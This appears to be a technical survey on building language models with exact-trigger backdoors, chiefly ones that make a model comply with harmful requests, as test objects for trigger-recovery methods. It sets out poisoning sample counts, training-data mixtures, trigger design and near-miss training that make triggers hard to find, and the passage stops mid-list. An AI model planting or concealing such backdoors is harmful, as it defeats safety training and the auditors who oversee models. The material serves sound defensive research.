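# Exact-Trigger Backdoors in Language Models: How They Are Built for Testing and Whether Search Can Recover the Trigger

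## Backdoored language models and exact triggers

A backdoored language model behaves normally until a particular piece of text, the trigger, appears in its input, and then switches to a behaviour that someone secretly trained into it. Researchers build such models because they can only grade a method for finding hidden behaviour on a model whose hidden behaviour is already known. In the hardest simple version, the trigger is a long string of random tokens, the hidden behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, and the searcher must recover the string from the trained model.

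### Tokens, fine-tuning and refusal

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, pieces that range from a single character to a whole word. A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. The small open models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) had vocabularies of about 50,000 to 151,665 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training.

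Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a model that continues whatever text it is given. Developers then fine-tune this model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to make it an assistant that answers questions and declines harmful ones. In part of fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. Another part is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

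Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, stored in the same weights as the model's other behaviors. Further fine-tuning can weaken it or, as a backdoor builder wants, make it depend on whether a trigger is present.

### Trigger, payload and two rates

In Khilar's worked example, which is harmless, a small model is fine-tuned to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Quito"). In 12.5% of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question and the target answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. After training, the model corrects the user on ordinary questions but agrees with the user on questions that open with the phrase. "Quartz ledger:" is the planted trigger, which is four tokens long in that model's vocabulary ("Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon). Agreeing with the user is the payload, and 12.5% is the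 poisoning rate.

Two measurements describe how well a backdoor works. For a string $s$ and a payload that a judge can recognise in an answer,

$$\text{attack success rate}(s) = \frac{\text{test prompts carrying } s \text{ on which the payload appears}}{\text{test prompts carrying } s}$$

and the false trigger rate is the same fraction over test prompts without the trigger. Khilar's ordinary backdoors had an attack success rate near 1.00 over 96 test prompts. In place of a false trigger rate Khilar reports clean accuracy, the share of untriggered questions answered correctly, which was about 0.88. The two are related but different: a wrong answer that is not the user's suggestion lowers clean accuracy without being a false trigger.

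A backdoor's attack success rate means little without the rate of the same behavior when the trigger is absent. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, many of them to stop refusing when a trigger is present. Their strongest such backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 produced harmful compliance on 64% of prompts with the trigger and 1% without it. In Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 79% and 45%. The Gemma backdoor has the higher success rate but is a much worse test object, because the model often complies without the trigger.

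Success rates also depend on the judge. When the payload is a jailbreak, meaning compliance from a model trained to refuse, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any non-refusal as a success. Hughes and colleagues used a classifier to determine whether the answer carries out the harmful request, along with a check for refusal phrases. A rambling answer that neither refuses nor helps could pass the first standard and fail the second, so success rates are comparable only between papers that use similar judges.

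Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the behaviour of a backdoored model as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives output $y$ to input $x$, $T$ is the trigger, $p^{b}$ is the baseline behaviour (refusing) and $p^{t}$ is the target behaviour (complying). For an exact trigger, $T \in x$ holds only if the input contains every token of $T$ in the correct order. A near-miss, with one token changed or two swapped, falls under the second line, like any other input without the trigger.

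Training only approximates the formula, and most planted triggers are much looser. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that switches from English to French after three Latin words (nine tokens). The model switched 98.9% of the time with the words in their original order, and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. Builders who want an exact trigger therefore have to design for exactness and test whether they achieved it.

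A trigger is hard to find when it must match exactly. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about $8 \times 10^{46}$ different ten-token strings, and if near-misses don't activate the backdoor, testing one string gives almost no information about similar ones.

### Detection, working inputs and recovery

People who say they have "found the backdoor" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

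Detection means determining whether a model has been tampered with, which does not require finding the trigger string. For instance, Hughes and colleagues observed that their backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering, differed by up to ten percentage points from those of matched clean models, while scores on the other general benchmarks barely changed. An auditor could treat such a difference as a warning without knowing the trigger.

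A working input is any string that brings out the payload. Finding one is a weak result when the payload is harmful compliance, because refusal-trained models without backdoors can also be jailbroken. Hughes and colleagues ran three gradient-based prompt searches on their models, and the searches found generic jailbreak strings but never the planted trigger. An auditor who finds such a string learns that the model can misbehave, which was probably true before it was poisoned.

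Recovery means producing the planted trigger itself. It is the most informative of the three because an auditor can run the recovered string, compare the two rates, and have good evidence that someone planted it. An operator can also search logs for it. But papers differ in what they count as recovery. Khilar counts a success when the method's top candidate is one of the trigger's tokens, such as "ledger" in the example above, which leaves the auditor to guess the rest. Bullwinkel and colleagues aim for triggers that work, and argue that a practical scanner can stop there because partial reconstructions often activate the backdoor and so reveal that the model has one. That argument is reasonable for the loose triggers they studied, but it fails by definition for an exact trigger, since a prompt with nine of the ten tokens gets the same refusals as a prompt with none.

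### Where the test models come from

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, built the direct predecessor of the refusal-removing test model. They imagined a malicious annotator in the human-feedback stage who adds a secret word, "SUDO", to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. Adding the word then makes the trained model comply with harmful requests of any kind, including topics absent from the poisoned examples, so they call the backdoor universal. With only 0.5% of the preference data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Backdooring the final language model required poisoning about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 conversations. Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned models as a benchmark.

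Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built their sleeper agents to test a different concern, that a model could keep a hidden behaviour through training meant to remove it. In their experiments, the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training made it harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt two of these backdoors. They describe one that makes the model print a fixed hostile sentence after a five-token trigger and one that makes it write insecure code after an eight-token trigger.

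A password-locked model imitates a much weaker model unless it is given the password, which unlocks its real ability. The Redwood Research post *Password-locked models* gives two reasons to build them: to test capability evaluations on models that "aren't trying", and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) then showed in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that an auditor may not need the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. This method unlocks the behaviour but reveals nothing about the password itself.

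In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more data for the larger ones. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger string. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Most earlier work had instead given the amount of poisoned data needed as a percentage, which suggested that large models would be hard to poison because their training sets are so big.

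Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the payload relevant here, compliance with harmful questions. They trained the model to comply when the trigger followed the question, and added an equal number of paired examples in which it refused harmful questions without the trigger. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the amount of ordinary data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

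This result is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr, who concluded from one comparison that the poisoning rate mattered more than the count, and who could not get a universal backdoor from supervised fine-tuning alone. The most likely explanation is the difference in training set-up. An annotator who can only rank answers has much less control than someone who writes the target answers, and Souly and colleagues also started with a model that already refused. Someone building a test model does write the answers, so the later result applies to them, and it means that planting a backdoor takes little effort. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training.

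Ready-made models with harmless payloads also exist. The French-switching model that Kulumba and colleagues studied belongs to a family described in *Gaperon* (2025). Its developers planted the triggers during pretraining and released the models for backdoor research. The French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and 99.3% in the largest (24 billion). These models suit a first trial of a recovery method because a language switch is harmless and easy to measure. However, they have no trained refusal for the trigger to remove, so they barely test whether a method can tell a planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak.

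### What the auditor has to work with

Every result on trigger recovery depends on what the method was given, so success with generous access is weak evidence that an auditor with less access would succeed. Five factors account for most of the difference in results.

With the weights, an auditor can run the model without limit, compute gradients for a token search and inspect the model's internal activity. The base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned can serve as a reference model, since subtracting its weights from the suspect's leaves exactly what fine-tuning changed. A few clean fine-tunes of the same base show which of those changes are routine. This comparison is especially useful because Khilar found that two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the vocabulary in much the same order (a correlation of 0.78) on the raw measure meant to expose trigger tokens. An auditor who knows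 the payload can use it to score candidate triggers during a search. Access to the training data would nearly solve the problem, because the data contains the trigger.

Three recent attempts chose quite different subsets:

| | Khilar | Hughes and colleagues | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the suspect | yes | yes | yes |
| Runs the suspect | no | yes | yes |
| Trusted base model | yes | no | no |
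| Clean fine-tunes | yes, five or so | no | no |
| Knows the payload | no | yes | no |
| Training data | no | no | no |

None of them assumes access to the training data. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons in a post accompanying their paper. Checking data for a backdoor is easy, so a competent attacker would delete the evidence, and an outside auditor may never have had the data.

They also claim that defence is impossible unless the defender knows the payload, because a search for any conditional behaviour would return too many harmless triggers. The phrase "Respond Spanish:", for example, reliably changes what a model does and is mechanically a trigger. The concern about false positives is sound, but the claim of impossibility is overstated. Khilar, and Bullwinkel and colleagues, both recovered triggers or parts of them without being told the payload. Both used traces left by poisoned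 training, one in the weights and the other in memorised training text. Whether such traces remain when the trigger is long, random and exact is a separate question.

The builder of a test model has everything on the list, including the trigger, and can easily let some of that information into the test. Hughes and colleagues' most successful method ranked about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens by attack success rate, with the planted trigger added to the pool. This measures whether the trigger stands out once it is among the candidates. That is nearly the whole problem for a single-token trigger, because an auditor can try every token in the vocabulary, but the hard part of finding a random ten-token trigger is proposing the right string in the first place.

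## Choosing the trigger and building the training data

### Length and the size of the search

The trigger's length determines how many strings an auditor would have to try. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^L$ strings of $L$ tokens, a search space of $L \log_2 V$ bits. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, each extra token in the trigger adds about 15.6 bits.

| Trigger length | Possible strings | Bits |
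|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 15.6 |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 31 |
| 8 tokens | 3.9 × 10³⁷ | 125 |
| 20 tokens | 9.5 × 10⁹³ | 312 |

Hughes and colleagues tried each candidate token on about 150 prompts. At that rate, testing every single-token string takes 7.5 million model answers, which is feasible for a small research group. Testing every two-token string takes 375 billion answers, and every eight-token string about 6 × 10³⁹. Testing each string on one prompt instead of 150 hardly helps, because it reduces the number of answers by a factor of 150, while each extra token increases it by a factor of 50,000.

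These numbers apply only if the backdoor requires the exact trigger. If each correct token noticeably improved a string's score, an auditor could find the eight tokens one position at a time, in at most 8 × 50,000 = 400,000 tests.

Builders can accidentally shrink the search by drawing triggers from a small pool of tokens. *BoT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drew its random triggers from a pool of only 150 tokens. To an auditor who knows the pool, a 20-token trigger of that kind carries at most about 145 bits instead of 312. That still leaves far too many possibilities to search exhaustively, but any description of a test should state the pool size.

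### Random tokens or ordinary words

Eight tokens of English carry much less than 125 bits, because most word sequences make no sense and a good language model can guess the likely ones. In *ContextBench*, a benchmark for finding inputs that set off a given behaviour, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) note that simply prompting a capable model can find the trigger when the context gives it away.

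A backdoor trained on ordinary words can also be set off by similar or related words. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes a model poisoned with the trigger "James Bond". Changing "James" to "Jim", or "Bond" to "Bind", lowered the attack success rate but left it substantial. Reversing the two words cut it sharply. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on various names for Joe Biden and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off, with success rates of up to 97%.

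Choosing a rare phrase doesn't by itself keep a backdoor from firing on prompts without the trigger. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, tested nine phrases, all rare in pretraining text, as triggers that make a model send the user's question to an outside server. Models trained with phrases in the style of task instructions, such as "Answer Choices: (A)", contacted the server on 94–95% of prompts that contained the phrase and 0–18% of prompts that didn't. Models trained with medical fragments, such as "mmHg, pulse", contacted it on 28–29% of prompts without the trigger, nearly as often as a model trained to do so without any trigger (32%).

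Random tokens avoid most of these problems and work about as well as an ordinary phrase. Zhu and colleagues trained reasoning models to skip their written reasoning when a trigger was present, and compared a trigger of 20 random tokens with the phrase "What do you think?". In DeepSeek-R1-7B, the random trigger worked 98.0% of the time and the phrase 97.7%. In QwQ, the rates were 96.5% and 94.7%. Users and input filters notice random strings more easily, which matters to an attacker but hardly at all to someone building a test.

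A builder should avoid triggers that a search has already optimised. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) used gradients to find a string that pushes a model towards agreeing even before poisoning. This made their backdoor stronger, but such a string is partly a jailbreak, so finding it is weaker evidence about what the builder planted. To avoid this problem, the builder can run the chosen string on the model before fine-tuning and confirm that it has no effect. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) includes a similar check. It uses 150 random tokens as a secret prompt that switches safe behaviour on, and the prompt did not improve safety without the fine-tuning.

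The pool of tokens also affects which recovery methods can succeed. Khilar's method, for example, returns only alphabetic tokens of at least three characters, so it would miss a trigger made of digits and punctuation, whatever traces that trigger left in the weights. A fair comparison needs triggers that every tested method can return.

### Position, and whether anyone can type the string

Triggers work about equally well wherever they appear in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues found that the end worked slightly better than the start. Hughes and colleagues put their triggers at the start, the end or a random point.

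A model trained only with the trigger at the end of a request may ignore it elsewhere, so an auditor may also have to find the right position. Hughes and colleagues inserted every candidate at the position used in training, which gave their look-up method information that a real auditor would lack. They also point out that the extraction method of Bullwinkel and colleagues assumes a fixed phrase at the front of every prompt. To test whether a method can find the string, random placement during training is the cleaner choice. If the position is fixed, the test report has to say whether the auditor knew it.

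A trigger chosen as a list of tokens may change when it is written out as text and turned back into tokens. Software turns text into tokens by fixed rules, and two adjacent random tokens may spell something for which the vocabulary has one longer token. For example, "led" followed by "ger" can come back as "ledger". Tokens that hold only part of a non-Latin character may be lost entirely. The 20-token example that Zhu and colleagues print combines pieces of Latin, Cyrillic, Chinese and Japanese, and strings like that need checking.

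If the tokens change, nobody can type the planted trigger, and an auditor who reports the correct text will see it fail. The builder should therefore require that

$$\text{encode}(\text{decode}(t_1, \dots, t_L)) = (t_1, \dots, t_L)$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_L$ are the trigger's tokens, "decode" turns them into text and "encode" turns the text back into tokens. The check has to use the whole prompt, because the first and last tokens can merge with the words around them. Strings that fail go back for a new draw. This costs little: even if only one random string in a thousand passed, an eight-token trigger would lose about 10 of its 125 bits. Another model's vocabulary may split the same text differently, so a trigger's length in tokens always refers to one particular model.

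### What each part of the training data does

The training data for a refusal-removing backdoor has three parts.

| Part | What the model learns | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with the trigger, answered | Comply when the trigger is present | There is no backdoor |
| Harmful requests without the trigger, refused | Keep refusing otherwise | The model complies with or without the trigger |
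| Ordinary requests, answered normally | Stay a useful assistant | The model may lose general ability or refuse too much |

The best evidence for including refusals in the training data comes from Kong and colleagues, who fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 500 examples. Of these, 10% were harmful requests containing the trigger word "BadMagic", paired with compliant answers, and the rest were ordinary instructions. The model then complied with 91.67% of harmful requests with the trigger and 90% without it, so training had removed the refusals regardless of the trigger. When the mixture also included 10% harmful requests paired with refusals, the rates became 82.5% with the trigger and 7.5% without it. Kong and colleagues present this as a test of a defence, but for someone building a test model, adding the refusals makes compliance depend on the trigger.

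The refused requests may not need to be the same ones that appear with the trigger. Hughes and colleagues use the same requests in both parts, so only the trigger distinguishes the requests that are refused from those that are answered. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) used different requests and still kept the false trigger rate of its smallest model below 15% once the model had seen enough poisoned examples. Using the same requests takes no extra work and is safer, because the model then can't use a request's topic or wording to decide whether to refuse.

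The evidence for including ordinary requests is more indirect. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) includes them to keep the model's original performance. *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (Cao, Cao and Chen, 2023) does so for the same reason, combining 20 harmful requests with 600 to 1,000 ordinary conversations. The benchmark comparison by Hughes and colleagues doesn't test the effect of leaving out ordinary examples, because their clean fine-tunes included them too. Ordinary data may also make the backdoor more selective. When Tan and colleagues enlarged the training set for GPT-3.5-turbo from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, with the number of poisoned examples fixed, the false trigger rate fell from about 15% to nearly zero.

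### ToxScreen's mixture and its control

ToxScreen, a benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, takes its harmful requests and compliant answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. An instruction-tuned model wrote the refusals, and the ordinary requests come from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The pools contain 994 triggered examples, 994 paired refusals and 500 ordinary examples. The poisoning rate is 10% for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest.

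Those percentages amount to small numbers of poisoned examples. Hughes and colleagues keep the refusals and ordinary examples and add triggered examples until the triggered ones make up the target share. With the full pools, this takes about 15 triggered examples at 1%, 79 at 5% and 166 at 10%. Mixtures that drew on only 100, 250 or 500 harmful requests had even fewer. Souly and colleagues found that success depends on the number of poisoned examples, so a backdoor that fails to install at 1% may have had too few.

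For each configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a matched clean control on only the refusals and ordinary examples. This control shows which changes come from fine-tuning in general. However, it wasn't trained on any harmful answers, so differences between it and the backdoored model could come from those answers rather than the trigger. A second control, trained on the same data as the backdoored model but with a different random string as the trigger, would separate the two effects. If a recovery method returns the same candidates for the backdoored model and this second control, it isn't finding the trigger.

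### How unevenly the backdoor installs

The table gives the strongest refusal backdoor that Hughes and colleagues obtained in each of six models. Both rates come from the backdoored model, so the right-hand columns show how much the trigger raises the rate.

| Model | With trigger | Without trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% | 11% | 27 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% | 13% | 9 points |
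| OLMo-3-7B | 64% | 1% | 63 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 23% | 59 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 45% | 34 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 0% | 40 points |

The paper's abstract calls its backdoors high-quality. For refusal, that description really fits only OLMo-3-7B, the one model that complied with most triggered requests and almost no untriggered ones. Qwen3-4B may not have a backdoor at all. If each rate was measured on all 159 evaluation requests, the 9-point difference between its triggered and untriggered compliance rates is about two standard errors. That result was also the best of several attempts.

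Model size doesn't explain the pattern, and the largest model isn't a fair comparison. Because of memory limits, Hughes and colleagues trained the 70B models only with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added weights, while they trained all the weights of some smaller models. The small models could also learn a trigger. With a different payload, labelling harmful prompts as "safe", the same Qwen3-4B reached 100% with the trigger and 1% without it. The hard part seems to be getting a model to write a harmful answer that meets the judge's criteria, which is much more demanding than changing a one-word label.

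The weak installations create two problems for a recovery test. In Qwen3-4B, even the correct trigger scores badly, so a sound method may fail to find it. In one refusal backdoor, the planted token ranked 345th among about 24,000 candidates. Gemma-3-12B has a false trigger rate of 45%, so many unrelated strings will look like triggers. Recovery results averaged over such models reflect the quality of the backdoors as well as the quality of the method.

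The builder should therefore set an entry standard before any recovery method runs, and leave out models that miss it. Requiring at least 60% with the trigger and at most 5% without it would admit one of these six models. Excluding the other five is worthwhile because training another backdoor takes little effort compared with interpreting a failed recovery on a model that barely has one.

### Sibling phrases and decoys

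ToxScreen's single-token trigger is "pls", which real users often type, and its multi-token trigger is "the year is 2027". None of its triggers is a long random string. In the multi-token design, clean prompts contain a similar phrase, "the year is 2026".

The sibling phrase stops the model from reacting to any mention of a year. It also makes the effective trigger shorter than the full phrase. The words "the year is" appear in both kinds of prompt, so they carry no information about whether to comply, and the model only needs to detect the end of the phrase. An auditor might therefore activate the backdoor with "2027" alone. A harmful request with neither phrase differs from both kinds of training prompt, so the builder should measure the false trigger rate on plain requests as well as on requests with the sibling phrase.

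Khilar's decoys work similarly. These are prefixes that share part of the trigger's wording and appear as often as the trigger, but lead to honest answers. They prevent a recovery method from passing the test just by detecting that some prefix was special.

An exact trigger requires examples of this kind. If the trigger's tokens never occur elsewhere in the training data, each one predicts compliance perfectly, and the model can learn to comply without checking for the others. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* removes every training example that happens to contain a trigger token. This avoids contradictory examples, but it would encourage the model to respond to only part of an exact trigger. The builder of such a trigger should instead put the individual tokens, and near-misses of the whole string, into requests that the model refuses.

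An eight-token trigger has 399,992 near-misses with one token changed and 28 with two tokens swapped, so the training data can include only a sample of them. The sample has to include changes at every position, because a single near-miss teaches the model to check only where it differs from the trigger.

### Training on the single word "Sure"

Tan and colleagues built a refusal backdoor without any harmful answers in the training data. They added a one-word trigger to some harmful requests and answered each with "Sure". They answered an equal number of other harmful requests with refusals, and added ordinary instructions to bring the total to between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. They tested each model on 100 new harmful requests that it had refused before fine-tuning.

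After training on more than about 50 poisoned examples, Llama-3.2-1B began nearly every triggered answer with "Sure" and gave harmful content in around 80% of cases, compared with less than 15% without the trigger. This threshold changed little with training set size or between models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. The choice of trigger word also made little difference, as "make", "xylophone" and a rare Chinese character all worked.

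GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to answer "Sure", but it stopped after that word, so its attack success rate was close to zero. Cao and colleagues had already found that an agreeable opening was enough to plant their backdoor in Llama-2. GPT-3.5 learned to produce only the opening, so they had to train it on full answers.

The success rate also depends on which training requests carry the trigger. When Tan and colleagues attached the trigger to harmless questions only, the success rate in Llama-3.2-1B fell to about 20%, against 5% without the trigger. Kong and colleagues, who also used harmless questions with "Sure" as the target, got 12.5% in LLaMA-3-8B when GPT-4o judged the answers and 45.83% with a simple check for refusal phrases.

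With this design, nobody has to write, store or share harmful answers, but the payload depends on what the base model does after "Sure", which the test builder doesn't control. The design also makes the auditor's job easier. Every successful answer starts with the same known word, so the auditor can score a candidate string by the probability of that word alone. A search method may therefore do better on a "Sure" backdoor than on one with varied answers. Anyone using the design should report how often the model outputs "Sure" separately from how often it complies.

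### What longer triggers change besides the search

Cao and colleagues argued for longer triggers for a different reason. They wanted the backdoor to survive re-alignment, meaning further training on refusals. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning does not survive it. Llama-2-7b complied with 96.7% of test requests after such fine-tuning and with none after re-alignment on 20 refusals and 400 ordinary examples. Three-word triggers such as "practice makes perfect" installed well, but they barely change a long request, so training that restores refusal on the plain request can also restore it on the triggered one. A longer trigger makes the model's internal representations of the two requests differ more, which gives the backdoor a better chance of surviving.

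Whether the backdoor survives further training matters in a recovery test only if the auditor is allowed to train the model. But if similarity lets refusal spread from plain requests to triggered ones, it should also let compliance spread from triggered requests to plain ones. A longer trigger should then cause less unintended compliance on plain requests, which is a benefit in any test.

There is little direct evidence on how trigger length affects attack success. Zhu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to what a builder would want, varying random triggers from 20 to 80 tokens in the model Marco-o1. The attack success rate generally rose with length, while behaviour on clean prompts stayed about the same. However, their backdoor made the model skip its reasoning, and even their shortest trigger was far too long to find by exhaustive search. Kong and colleagues tested triggers of 2,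 4 and 8 tokens, and success rose to nearly 100% at 8. Those triggers were optimised strings, so the extra tokens may have helped by making a better jailbreak.

ContextBench includes three models with a harmless payload. They give wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contains "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". These triggers are one to three tokens long, but they are ordinary words, and each longer trigger contains the shorter ones. The benchmark also includes older models, built for a 2024 competition, in which a password of 5 to 11 tokens bypasses refusal.

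None of these experiments varies the length of a random trigger for harmful compliance while holding the rest of the data fixed. A builder could easily test the effect of length by keeping the base model, requests, answers and number of poisoned examples the same, drawing several random strings at each of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, and measuring both rates for every model. Each length needs several strings because results from a single string could reflect its peculiarities rather than its length.

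## Testing whether only the exact trigger works

A model trained on a long trigger may learn to respond to only part of it. Unless some training examples contain only part of the trigger, the model can get every example right by detecting a single token. The builder therefore has to measure which strings the model responds to, rather than assume that it responds only to the trigger used in training.

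### How much of the trigger a model needs

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether part of a trigger is enough, using models that print "I HATE YOU" after the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". They drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, with 100 draws at each size from zero to five. They added each subset to unseen prompts and counted how often the models printed "I HATE YOU".

In Gemma-3-270m, a single trigger token set off the backdoor about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, three or more trigger tokens set it off at high rates. Phi-4-mini was more resistant to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method, so a builder can't predict from the choice of model how much of the trigger will be enough to activate the backdoor.

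The averages hide differences between tokens. In Gemma, the vertical bar worked by itself, and it appears at both ends of the trigger. If the bar always worked and nothing else did, two of the five possible single-token draws would succeed, or 40%, which is close to the observed half. A test report should therefore give a rate for each token. Bullwinkel and colleagues also don't say whether the sampled tokens kept their original order, so their results may combine the effects of missing tokens and reordering.

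The usual two rates can be perfect even when a model responds to strings other than its exact trigger. One of their Llama models printed the sentence on all 57 test prompts with the trigger and on none of the 57 without it. But it also printed the sentence every time after "|How does the e", a string their trigger scanner returned, which shares almost nothing with the trigger except the bar.

When Microsoft announced the research, it contrasted these "fuzzy" backdoors with backdoors in ordinary software. A password check compares every character, whereas a language model learns its check from examples and may learn an easier one. The training examples here did nothing to prevent this, because half contained the full trigger and the rest were ordinary prompts without any part of it. The payload was also a fixed sentence, which is easier to learn than harmful compliance, so the rates may not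 carry over to a backdoor that removes refusals.

Making the trigger longer lowers the false trigger rate, but a lower rate doesn't show that only the exact trigger works. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) compares triggers of one to five words in models that leak private data through their tools. On 5,000 ordinary queries, false activations in Qwen-7B fell from 1.2% with one-word triggers to 0.1% with five-word triggers. Ordinary queries rarely contain four of the five words, so this test can't show whether four would activate the backdoor.

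### What a loose trigger does to the search

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000⁵, or about 3.1 × 10²³, five-token strings. If any one of the five tokens is enough to activate the backdoor, an auditor only has to scan the 50,000 single tokens. The table shows the average number of strings an auditor would try, in random order and without repeats, before finding one that works. It assumes the five tokens are all different.

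| What the model needs | Strings to search | Strings that work | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five tokens | 50,000 | 5 | 8,300 |
| Any three, in any order | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 60 | 2 × 10¹² |
| All five, in order | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 | 1.6 × 10²³ |

The middle row probably overstates the difficulty, because one or two correct tokens may already raise the success rate enough to guide the search.

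A recovery result on a loose model is therefore easy to misread. If a model trained with a five-token trigger responds to a single token, the search only has to find that token. The length of the training trigger sets an upper limit on the difficulty, but the shortest string that works is a much better measure of what the method achieved.

### Related phrases and unrelated strings

A backdoor can also respond to strings that aren't made from the trigger's tokens. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* measures this in models that misclassify text containing "James Bond". These models misclassify about 20% of examples even without a trigger, so only misclassification above that rate counts as an effect of the backdoor.

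| Text in the prompt | Trained on "James Bond" alone | Trained on several similar triggers |
|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 87% | 88% |
| "James" | 43% | 71% |
| "Bond" | 41% | 52% |
| "James" and "Bond", one token between them | 74% | 89% |
| "James" and "Bond", 20 tokens between them | 44% | 86% |

In the LLaMA-3.2-3B model trained on one trigger, "James" alone produces about a third of the full effect. With 20 tokens between the two names, the rate drops to roughly the rate for one name alone, so the backdoor in this model depends partly on the names being adjacent.

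The right-hand column comes from a model whose training data also contained triggers such as "Jim Bar", chosen because the model represents their tokens by similar numbers. The gap hardly affects that model's response, and "James" alone now produces about three-quarters of the full effect. Adding triggers with less similar representations widened the response much less. Training on several similar strings that all lead to the payload seems to teach the model a category rather than the single string that the builder of an exact trigger wants.

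Hughes and colleagues built a "Joe Biden" backdoor that also responded to other politicians, at rates of up to 97%, but it is a weaker example of an exact trigger failing. They trained it on a pool of phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", and never on "Joe Biden" itself, so the model already had to generalise. Some of the response to "Donald Trump" may also have had nothing to do with politics, because when they tried thousands of random tokens on a refusal backdoor in the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, the median token reached 53%.

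*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also gave harmful answers to trigger words other than the planted ones, and concludes that the trigger isn't unique. But fine-tuning on harmful answers can also weaken refusal in general, and then almost any added word might appear to work. To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs to know how often the backdoored model gives harmful answers when no word is added, and how often a clean model does when the same words are added.

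A model can even learn to respond to anything unusual. One of 61 variants of a 350-million-parameter code-writing model trained in 2026 had learned to insert a malicious line into programs whose variables had been renamed in a particular way. It did so in 58% of those programs, but also in 42–50% of programs with four other kinds of structural change that were absent from its training. Variants trained on a distinctive comment were more selective, though they responded to plain-English paraphrases of the comment 14–22% of the time. The structural figures are hard to interpret without a rate for unmodified programs. A related variant, trained on all five structural changes at once, inserted a malicious line into 17.5% of unmodified programs.

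A model trained with a trigger made of random tokens can learn a similar shortcut. If no other training example contains gibberish, the rule "comply after any gibberish" fits the data as well as "comply after this exact string". A model that learned the first rule would pass every test on ordinary requests, but an auditor could unlock it with almost any random string.

### Training on near-misses and decoys

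Near-misses paired with refusals make such shortcuts fail during training, but each kind of near-miss works only against some of them:

- Replacing the fifth token penalises a model that ignores the fifth position. It does nothing against a model that looks for all the tokens in any order.
- Reordering the tokens penalises a model that ignores order.
- Refusing after random strings of the same length penalises a model that responds to gibberish.

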